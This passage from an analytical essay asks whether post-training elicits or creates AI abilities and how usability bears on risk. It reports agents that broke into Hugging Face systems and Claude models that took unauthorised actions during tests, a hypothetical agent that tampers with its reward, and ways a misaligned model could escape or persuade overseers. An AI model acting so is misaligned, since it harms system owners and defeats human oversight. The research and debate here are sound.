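Wang and colleagues call their result a new capability because, in their view, a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on some exams, and by that standard many such problems would have counted as solvable before training. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how many attempts to allow.

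The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, because RLVR raises the average reward without protecting each skill. The Qwen models declined much less.

### Accessible support

One could avoid choosing a number of attempts by asking, as Lv and colleagues do, whether the base model gives a solution any probability at all. But nearly every solution passes that test, because of how a language model calculates probabilities. It computes a number $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts these numbers with the softmax function,

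$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so it assigns every finite text a positive probability. Even a tiny model that writes gibberish assigns a positive probability to a correct proof of any theorem.

In practice, some probabilities do become zero because of how developers sample from the model. Many sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, as Yue and colleagues did in their tests. A solution that needs even one token from the remaining 5% can then never appear, however many attempts the model gets. Changing this setting makes the solution possible again, but that would hardly count as giving the model a new ability.

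Li and Liu therefore rely on accessible support, which depends on a budget. Training is elicitation if it makes a behaviour already in the accessible support more reliable, and capability creation if it brings a new behaviour into that support. They distinguish four regimes, and the examples in the table are illustrative.

| Regime | Situation before training | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
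| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often produces the behaviour, and the training data shows it | Answering a question instead of adding more questions | Makes the behaviour consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Complete solutions appear, but rarely | A competition problem that the model solves twice in 256 attempts | Makes rare solutions common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling loses | A long program that works only after many partial versions | Adds search, rewards for useful steps, or interaction with tools, so that partial progress survives |
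| Unsupported | Neither the model nor its training data comes near the behaviour | Quoting a document written after pretraining | Has nothing to strengthen until new information arrives |

Tail reweighting is the easiest regime to mistake for creation, because a rare behaviour can suddenly become common and a benchmark score can jump. Li and Liu would settle such cases by giving the base model more attempts. They also object to comparing RLVR with supervised tuning on weak examples, since RLVR has the advantage of a checker. A fairer comparison would be supervised tuning on solutions the checker has approved. Yuan and colleagues came close to this by using the same data for both methods, and reinforcement learning still did better. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers a possible reason. In its experiments, supervised tuning on the model's own successful attempts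 led to many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on procedures the model could reuse.

The boundary of the unsupported regime is less clear than Li and Liu's mathematics suggests. They define the regime by a probability of exactly zero, just after explaining that such zeros are too rare to be useful. They also describe it as unreachable with the current model, budget and training process, which is more sensible but leaves no sharp line between the regimes. An ability that counts as unreachable can become merely rare when more attempts are allowed, and no theory specifies how many to allow.

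### Solutions and their parts

Accessible support measures whether a model can reach a complete solution, but it doesn't predict what training will do when the model can't. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) adds a second measurement to predict this.

Full-solution support is the model's pass@k at the largest practical k. Atomic primitive coverage measures whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the results so far. Qu takes the success rate on the weakest step, because one missing step can ruin a solution. Together the measurements give three learning regimes:

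- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes finds complete solutions. RLVR should make those solutions more frequent, with larger gains at small k than at large k.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. RLVR may teach it to, if it succeeds at least occasionally during training. Otherwise it needs some examples of combined steps, or rewards for partial progress.
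- **Acquisition-limited:** the model can do neither. It probably has to learn the missing steps from new data first.

A model might also solve whole problems while failing tests of the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are wrong, or that the model is using a shortcut or another method.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models, each with fewer than 2 billion weights, received different supervised training and then identical RLVR. The table shows how many of 150 test problems each model solved in 64 attempts, before and after RLVR.

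| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Models that had learned both operations separately could do each almost perfectly but solved no problems that mixed them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did not help two of the three models, because they never produced a correct solution to reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough to change that. RLVR then raised scores at 64 attempts as well as at one, as one would expect if it was teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

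The Gemma model is the exception. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before RLVR and solved half of the problems afterwards. Qu found in the training records that the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so RLVR had a few successes to build on. An evaluator with only the test problems would have concluded that the model lacked the ability and that training created it, but would have found faint traces of it beforehand by sampling the training problems.

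The experiments give stronger evidence for full-solution support as a predictor than for primitive coverage. Models trained on F alone and then on 300 mixed problems scored close to zero on G by itself. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RLVR improved them considerably. Qu acknowledges that coverage has not yet been shown to improve the prediction. The tasks are also far simpler than real mathematics, where a problem has several possible solutions and nobody can list the steps with confidence.

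Even so, the framework helps explain results that seem to conflict. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base model could already solve occasionally, and they found that training amplified existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues deliberately created a model that had the component skills but could not combine them, and it learned to do so with training. Earlier training also matters. According to Qu's account of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model could raise scores at large k, whereas supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to raise them only at small k.

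### Larger training runs

OpenAI's argument that InstructGPT's training mostly unlocked existing abilities depended on that training being small compared with pretraining. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the ratio between the two would be about 60 times InstructGPT's, and the argument would no longer apply. More compute allows more attempts, so training can find and reward rarer solutions, though the larger ratio alone wouldn't prove that training had created new abilities.

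Yue and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 responses per problem, so it made about 230 attempts at each problem. They then tested whether the trained and base models could solve problems within 256 attempts. Training had searched each problem no more thoroughly than the test did, so it is not very surprising that training found little that the base model couldn't find in the test.

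Now suppose that a correct solution appears once in 5,000 attempts. A run that makes 230 attempts has about a 4.5% chance of finding it. With 60 times as many attempts, the chance is 94%, and RLVR can then make the solution common. A user who could make only 256 attempts had a 5% chance of seeing that solution before training, so for this user the ability is new. The developer, who could make many more attempts, could say just as correctly that the model already had the ability and training only elicited it.

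When Yue and colleagues ran the same training for longer, the test score at 256 attempts fell, so repeating the same problems is not enough to create new abilities. Raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the score with many attempts, but it stayed below the base model's. They left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. Their largest model had 32 billion weights. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results, might produce abilities that their single-answer tasks did not. Their result therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on RLVR or describe training at scales they didn't test.

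### Classifying a technique

Whether a technique such as RLVR elicits an ability or creates one depends on the model, the task and the number of attempts allowed. Qu applied one RLVR procedure to different versions of Qwen3-1.7B. It did nothing for the version that had learned F and G separately. A version trained on 300 mixed problems already solved 89% of the test in 64 attempts, and RLVR raised its first-attempt score from 75% to 99%, which is elicitation. RLVR let a version trained on only 100 mixed problems solve about 30% more of the test problems in 64 attempts, which counts as creation for anyone limited to that many attempts.

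To classify a technique in a particular case, a researcher would have to do the following:

1. Choose the task and the budget before seeing any results. The budget should cover attempts, prompting, tools and light tuning, and it should match what the people of interest could afford.
2. Give the untrained model that whole budget, with a prompt that suits it, and check that its successes rest on valid work. If it fails $n$ times out of $n$, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a model with that rate would fail every time in 5% of such tests. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures.
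3. Repeat the test after training, at small and large k. Only a gain at the full budget, on problems that the untrained model could not solve, indicates creation.
4. Test the steps separately. If the model could already do them all, training taught it to combine them or made it more reliable. If it couldn't, training probably supplied something new.
5. Record what information entered the training, and from where.

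The last point is easy to overlook when a method has "reinforcement learning" in its name. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) looked for problems near or beyond the limit of what a base model could solve, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Scores rose with one attempt and with 256 attempts, for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. By the test in step 3, this training created a capability, but much of the gain may have come from the teacher's guidance. To find out, researchers would need one run with the same reinforcement learning and no teacher, and another with the teacher's guidance alone.

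## The case that only raw competence matters for risk

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Soon after ChatGPT's release, when other safety researchers were arguing that this work had done more harm than good, he published a defence of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk that matters most is that AI systems escape human control. To do this they would need particular abilities, such as finding a way to overpower the people who oversee them.
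2. RLHF does not appear to raise the abilities that are directly relevant to this risk.
3. RLHF therefore adds to the risk only indirectly, by making AI systems more useful, which brings money into the field and speeds up progress.
4. The indirect effect is small, and avoiding RLHF would gain little time, because progress would speed up again later.
5. RLHF has benefits for safety. Researchers learn more about how it fails, and can build better methods on it, once someone has made it work.

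Christiano concludes that the fear of speeding up AI is not a good reason to avoid research on RLHF. This is a weaker claim than that usability has no effect on risk. He also doesn't think RLHF research is good by default, and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. That premise fits GPT-4's nearly unchanged exam average after RLHF, but it fits METR's results less well, because post-training made GPT-4 six times as successful at agent tasks. Escaping human control, if an AI system could do it at all, would take many steps, so it would resemble METR's tasks more than a multiple-choice exam. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that gain came from RLHF rather than other training, so the premise is plausible but unproven. The premise is weaker still for RLVR, which enabled some models in Qu's experiments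 to solve problems they had failed in 64 attempts. An argument about RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 therefore does not automatically apply to all post-training.

Christiano compares avoiding RLHF with lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This could make sense for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm that taxes do to society, because everyone has to put up with a worse system in the meantime. He sees a similar problem with keeping AI awkward to use so that people will invest less in it.

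The comparison to a bad tax code works only if the people who suffer from the awkwardness are the same people the policy is meant to help. Taxpayers bear the burden of a bad tax code and can vote on it. But the users of a convenient AI product get the benefit, while any catastrophe would fall on everyone. Cigarettes may be a closer comparison for someone who thinks AI progress is already too fast, since someone who wants less smoking has no reason to help make cigarettes taste better. Christiano's case therefore needs more than the analogy, and most of its other support comes from his claim that delay now leads to faster change later.

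If only raw competence matters for risk, the safety research that deserves the most suspicion may be work that deliberately produces dangerous failures, rather than RLHF. Christiano wanted researchers to build small, controlled examples of such failures, such as an agent that behaves well until it can seize control of its own reward. A commenter worried that realistic examples would require capability advances. In his story, two researchers train an agent that doesn't tamper with its reward because a simple check punishes it whenever it gets close. To make the demonstration more realistic, they also reward the agent for exploring. The agent gets better at its task and, once it has learned enough about its surroundings, tampers with the reward in a single attempt. The researchers have demonstrated a danger, but they have also shown other people that rewarding exploration produces more capable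 agents. Christiano replied that researchers can produce such failures by giving weak systems the motive and the opportunity, without finding any new source of ability. Both could be right about different experiments.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused ability that people can suddenly put to use later. Christiano thinks that avoiding RLHF would create one. People would underestimate what AI systems can do, so they would invest less and progress would slow. When they eventually discovered their mistake, investment would rise sharply, and change would be faster and more abrupt than if they had known all along. He expects most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real failures instead of imagining them. He would therefore rather lose time now than at that stage. He would also prefer that the first AI able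 to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since a field that already spends a lot has less room to scale up suddenly.

To see what this argument depends on, suppose the best model's raw competence starts at 20 points. Suppose also that governments and companies begin serious safety work when they see a model perform at 45 points, and that a model becomes dangerous when people can get it to perform at 72.

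With early elicitation, people know from the start how to get 90% of the raw competence out of a model. The products sell well, and the revenue funds a 10-point rise in raw competence each year. After 3 years, raw competence is 50 and performance is 45. After 6 years, raw competence is 80 and performance is 72, so society has 3 years between the warning and the danger.

With late elicitation, people elicit only 50% of raw competence. Less money comes in, so raw competence rises by 8 points a year. It reaches 80 after 7.5 years, but the best performance anyone has seen is 40, so nobody is alarmed. Then someone finds the missing technique and performance jumps to 72. The danger arrives a year and a half later than with early elicitation, but people get no warning before it does.

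Count each year of safety work before the warning as 1 unit of progress and each year after it as $v$ units. Early elicitation gives $3 + 3v$ units before the danger, and late elicitation gives 7.5. Delay is better if

$$7.5 > 3 + 3v, \quad \text{that is, if } v < 1.5$$

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Scenario | Years before the warning | Years from warning to danger | When delay gains safety |
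|---|---|---|---|
| Early elicitation | 3 | 3 | (comparison) |
| Late: technique found after 7.5 years | 7.5 | 0 | $v$ below 1.5 |
| Late: technique found after 5 years, growth stays at 8 points a year | 5 | 2.5 | $v$ below 4 |
| Late: technique found after 5 years, growth then rises to 15 points a year | 5 | 1.3 | $v$ below 1.2 |
| Late products, but evaluators report the full 90% from the start | 3.75 | 3.75 | Always |

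Delay reduces safety if late work is much more productive than early work and either the technique stays hidden until models are dangerous or its discovery sets off a rush of spending. If the technique is discovered earlier and spending doesn't surge, delay probably improves safety. The last row of the table shows the best outcome. It requires someone to measure what models can do and publish the results while products stay clumsy, and it assumes that those results don't attract the investment that clumsy products were discouraging.

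Simple techniques probably don't go undiscovered for 7.5 years. Christiano himself says that several people independently found chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release. If most elicitation techniques are this easy to find, overhangs are short, and a researcher who withholds one gains little time and adds little danger.

Christiano later gave rough numbers for a related case, agents made by putting scaffolds around language models. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He accepted that other people might reasonably put this figure anywhere from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of safety work close to the danger is worth about two days now. If the share of time lost later is $c$, the benefit of delaying agents by a day is

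$$1 - cv$$

days of present safety work. With $c = 0.5$ and $v = 2$ the benefit is exactly zero, which fits his description of the overall effect as ambiguous. With $c = 0.9$ it is $-0.8$, and with $c = 0$ it is the whole day.

He notes that $c$ can't be large for every kind of progress. If everything in AI happened one day sooner, powerful AI would also arrive one day sooner, so $c$ must average zero across all progress. An overhang builds up only where people are investing less than they soon will. The overhang argument is therefore reasonable for RLHF in 2017, when few people worked on it, but much weaker for accelerating post-training today, when developers already invest heavily in it.

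### Telling people what models can do

The last row of the table is close to a proposal that Christiano made in 2023. He argued that safety researchers should publish what they learn about the abilities and limits of language models, especially agents. This would include test tasks, results, and even small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. Many safety researchers had been reluctant to publish such work because it might attract investment or help people build better agents.

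Christiano's main reason was that it is dangerous to be surprised by what AI can do. A company that underestimates its model may not protect the weights from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. People who build language models already have a good sense of the models' abilities, so published results mostly inform outsiders. He put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster AI progress, and called this a wild guess.

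He also argued that scaffolds are a relatively safe way to reach any given level of ability. A scaffold can split a job into steps that people can read and check, so a smaller model can do work that would otherwise need a larger one. In that case, elicitation directly reduces risk because people get the same performance from a system with less raw competence.

The replies were mixed. One critic agreed that sharing results was probably good but doubted that agents would keep working in readable steps. He expected developers to train them with reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make them hard to check. Christiano expected such training to improve performance only marginally. The critic's forecast of how developers would build agents has held up better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats reinforcement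 learning with tools as a routine part of building frontier models. But OpenAI's monitoring systems read the reasoning its models write out, so some of the readability Christiano valued has survived.

Other people made narrower objections:

- Work on agents today also teaches people how to build them, so they will get more out of each new model when it arrives. This would reduce the overhang and increase the speed of later progress at the same time.
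- Companies might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. One commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, without saying which model achieved it.
- The argument assumes that the next big jump in ability won't itself be catastrophic. If it might be, a warning that comes with the jump is too late.
- Nobody has a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appear, so it would be better to limit capabilities now than to invest in warnings.

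The last objection is to the value of $v$. Time after a warning is worth more than time before it only if people use the later time well.

### Misuse by novices and by experts

Christiano was mainly concerned with AI systems taking control, but usability matters directly for misuse by people with little skill. A novice cannot fine-tune a model and often can't tell which of fifty answers is right, so what they can do with the model is closer to its default performance than to its raw competence.

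Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests to these models were turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

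The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is good evidence against a benefit as large as the one they assumed, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

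Other results suggest a small benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, although chance could explain the difference. The group with models also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the most informative single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less trust than an analysis planned in advance, because they ran it after seeing how few people finished.

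There is evidence that both raw competence and usability were problems. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, which points to a lack of competence. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that four hours of training with language models may have been too little. Some of the work also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text.

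A third group would help separate these explanations. Its members would use the same models, but an expert in prompting would write their questions. If they did much better than the other novices, usability was holding the novices back.

The trial measured how mid-2025 models, used through an ordinary interface, affected novices in an already equipped laboratory. The participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project. Newer models, better scaffolds and more skilled users could all change the result, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

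The view that only raw competence matters is wrong for this kind of misuse, because an interface that asked novices the right questions and caught their mistakes could make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

The view is more plausible for expert attackers, who can write careful prompts, build scaffolds and check results. Even then, usability matters because many safeguards work by making an ability harder to reach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra is far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, but when OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%.

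How much this protects anyone depends on the attacker's budget, just as pass@k does. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 25 requests would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{25} \approx 89\%$$

This shows why refusals alone would stop a casual user much more reliably than a persistent one. It doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed, because real requests are not independent and OpenAI also uses monitoring and restricts who gets full access. As attackers become more skilled and patient, risk depends less on a model's default performance and more on its raw competence.

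### Models pursuing their own aims

A model that works against its developers needs no friendly interface, but whether it could use an ability they have not elicited depends on what has kept the ability hidden. Such a model may be a less clear case for the view that only raw competence matters than it seems.

If an ability needs only a good prompt to appear, a capable agent can probably write that prompt itself. Agents write their own plans and instructions, and often their own tools, as Astra did when it wrote programs to get through a maze. So the fact that a developer has never thought of the right prompt offers little protection.

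An ability that works once in a thousand attempts is harder to use, because the model needs many attempts and a way to recognise success. A model trying to break into a computer can tell whether an attack worked, though repeated failures may alert the defenders. It may get only one attempt to talk an overseer into granting more access. On a task like that, even a model with its own aims is limited to roughly its default performance.

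An ability that appears only after fine-tuning is even harder for a model to use, because the model would first need access to its own weights and enough computing power to train a copy of itself. This would be a serious obstacle for most models today, but less so for a model that a company uses to do AI research, because that work includes training other models.

Elicitation can therefore also raise the risk from a misaligned model. As in the example of the 100-step task, making each step more reliable can turn a hopeless task into a feasible one, and this applies to a plan to escape as well as to a customer's software project. A base model that responds to a question with more questions is also unlikely to pursue any goal for long. Training it into a dependable agent lets customers use its abilities, and would let a misaligned agent use them for its own goals.

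Christiano could reply that this makes elicitation under supervision more valuable, because if developers don't find out what a model can reliably do, the model may be the first to use an ability they missed. This is a reasonable argument for eliciting abilities in tests, but it doesn't show that making a model a more reliable agent for millions of users leaves the risk unchanged.

### Why safety tests require full elicitation

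Developers' safety frameworks specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without stronger protections. Under these frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators are expected to make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities before concluding that it lacks them.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester used a poor prompt. Attackers may have more time than the tester did, and somebody may invent a better scaffold a month after the model's release. METR improved its agents for these reasons. An evaluator who underestimates a model could approve a dangerous release, while one who overestimates it causes delay and expense.

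OpenAI's framework sets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by what a model can do at its best. A model can meet it by finding previously unknown security flaws and building working attacks on them, across many well-protected systems, without human help. OpenAI judged that Astra could do this "with the right tools and access". Astra's published results came from a version with the fuller access that OpenAI gives for defensive security work, while most customers use a more restricted version. In one expert-led test, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

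People who think that only raw competence matters can point out that the threshold doesn't depend on what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary request, so a model can't pass the test by being awkward to use. They can also point out that full elicitation reduces the overhang of unused abilities, because evaluators find them before the public does.

People who think usability matters can cite the same rule. Evaluators have to work hard at elicitation because prompts and scaffolds change what a system can do in practice, and therefore how dangerous it is. OpenAI's decision to release Astra also depended on more than the model's raw competence. Crossing the threshold meant Astra needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then judged the risk with those safeguards in place.

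The requirement does show that a company can find out what a model can do without making that performance available to everyone. A prompt or scaffold from a safety test can still end up in a product, but testing offers much of the warning that Christiano wants from elicitation, with less of the commercial effect.

### The pauses in reinforcement learning in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their reinforcement learning. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until restarting it on 28 August.

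OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was its agents' behavior in July, when they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The second was a model's potential capabilities, as early evidence suggested that Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, might reach the Critical level.

Anthropic's pause followed incidents involving its Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had reported three cases in July in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all these cases, the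 models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards, as the testers intended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

The pauses are good evidence that post-training can be dangerous for reasons largely unrelated to creating new abilities. Reinforcement learning runs agents many times with tools, so a badly isolated training environment can cause harm before anyone releases the model. The training can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it is working to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour. An agent that learns to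 get a high score by any available route has become more willing to use the abilities it has, and may have gained no new ones.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning made the models more competent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test of their ability to attack computer systems, so OpenAI was already eliciting that ability on purpose, and the agents used it on the wrong target. Astra's results show a large increase in competence over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two finished models may differ in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning.

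OpenAI's later tests also show that a more competent model can behave less dangerously. The company recreated the conditions of the incident with the hardest tasks and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, so a prediction based on raw competence alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a kind of failure it already knew about, and Anthropic's experience is a reason not to assume that a model that passes will behave well elsewhere.

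The pauses are also relevant to the overhang argument. Critics had doubted that anyone would respond usefully to a warning, and OpenAI did respond. When it determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, which it estimated adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. But the incident and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done in response to test results alone. Christiano's argument also depends on people making good use of years, and the longest delay to a major training run that either company described lasted weeks.

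## How usability leads to deployment, investment and racing

The argument that usability matters for risk depends on a chain of effects that runs from users to revenue, investment, competitors and finally capability research. Money can leak away at every link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tuning method earns a company an extra $1 billion and persuades investors to add $2 billion. If 30% of this money goes into capability research, and half of that would have gone there anyway, the method has added

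$$3 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

billion dollars to capability research. If only 10% goes into capability research and 80% of that would have gone there anyway, the figure falls to $60 million. People who agree that every link exists can therefore still disagree widely about the result.

### From users to money

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic data that it reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. About 13 million people visited on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December. The analysts could not recall any consumer internet application growing faster in the previous 20 years.

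ChatGPT's popularity is strong evidence that a more usable product attracts users, but weaker evidence about the effect of tuning, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Compared with the original GPT-3, ChatGPT had a better underlying model, RLHF and a free chat window that anyone could use. People who had tried earlier models disagreed about which of these changes mattered. One forum commenter thought the free, convenient interface explained most of the excitement, and that a model tuned with cruder methods would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. Another had run small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a human, using text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned on good examples without RLHF. That model did poorly, and ChatGPT seemed clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. A third found ChatGPT's interface about as convenient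 as the earlier one and was more impressed that ChatGPT could keep track of a longer conversation.

Free users cost a company money, so ChatGPT's users initially attracted investment because of what people expected to earn later. Those expectations rose quickly. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) already described business leaders as losing sleep over generative AI when ChatGPT was less than two months old.

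However, Microsoft first invested in OpenAI long before there was a popular chatbot. It put in $1 billion in 2019, when it wasn't clear what an ordinary person would use OpenAI's language models for. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft a new model. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, it was significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, and it led Microsoft to look for ways to build GPT into its search engine, Bing. This is evidence for the view that raw competence matters most, since Microsoft did not need a popular product to see what the model could do. Companies and investors without a private demonstration had less evidence of what OpenAI's models could do until ChatGPT came out.

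A coding tool gives more direct evidence that usability brings in revenue. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT could finish a partly written program. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a product people would pay for, and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, turned this ability into an autocomplete tool called Copilot. Some Microsoft executives objected that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. GitHub launched it anyway in 2021, under a name that suggests a helper whose advice the pilot can ignore. Microsoft later charged $10 a month for it, and within a year Copilot's annual revenue had passed $100 million.

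Copilot made money with an unreliable model because a programmer can read a suggestion in seconds and reject it. In the bookkeeping example, cutting the time needed to check an answer had the same effect. But OpenAI had also trained Codex, the model behind Copilot, on a large amount of code, so the revenue came from the model's added coding ability as well as the convenient form of its suggestions.

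### The estimates by Habryka and Christiano

Christiano argued in defence of RLHF that it was not very important to companies' profits at the time. He thought imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies could fix many obvious problems with other tricks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that this was a strange thing to say just after the success of ChatGPT.

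Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. It had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, because only Anthropic had set up a similar RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

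Christiano disagreed with nearly every step. He listed other reasons for ChatGPT's success:

- OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers.
- Far more people could easily try it.
- The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT came as a surprise and went viral.

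He thought a model trained on good conversations without RLHF would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do would have closed anyway, probably by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT surprised people a few months earlier than they would otherwise have been surprised, so it makes more sense to ask how much investment came sooner, and by how long, than to count $10 billion as new money.

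He also complained that Habryka's way of assigning credit would produce credits that add up to more than the total investment in AI. That investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, the invention of better model designs and much else, and the same method would credit each of these with a huge sum.

Habryka answered with a calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside established companies. He guessed that this total varied by about 50% from year to year and that half of the variation depended on which products took off. This left

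$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50 \quad \text{to} \quad 500 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 125$$

billion dollars for products to explain. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years. The calculation tests whether $10 billion is plausible, but it doesn't produce the figure, because Habryka started with $10 billion and worked out what share it implied.

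Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. An extra $10 billion out of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and he was probably happy to accept that. He also corrected his own complaint about adding up the credit. When causes are independent, it is the squares of their effects that add up, so 100 causes worth $10 billion each produce a typical variation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

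billion dollars. A field whose investment varies by $100 billion therefore has room for many causes as large as the one Habryka proposed.

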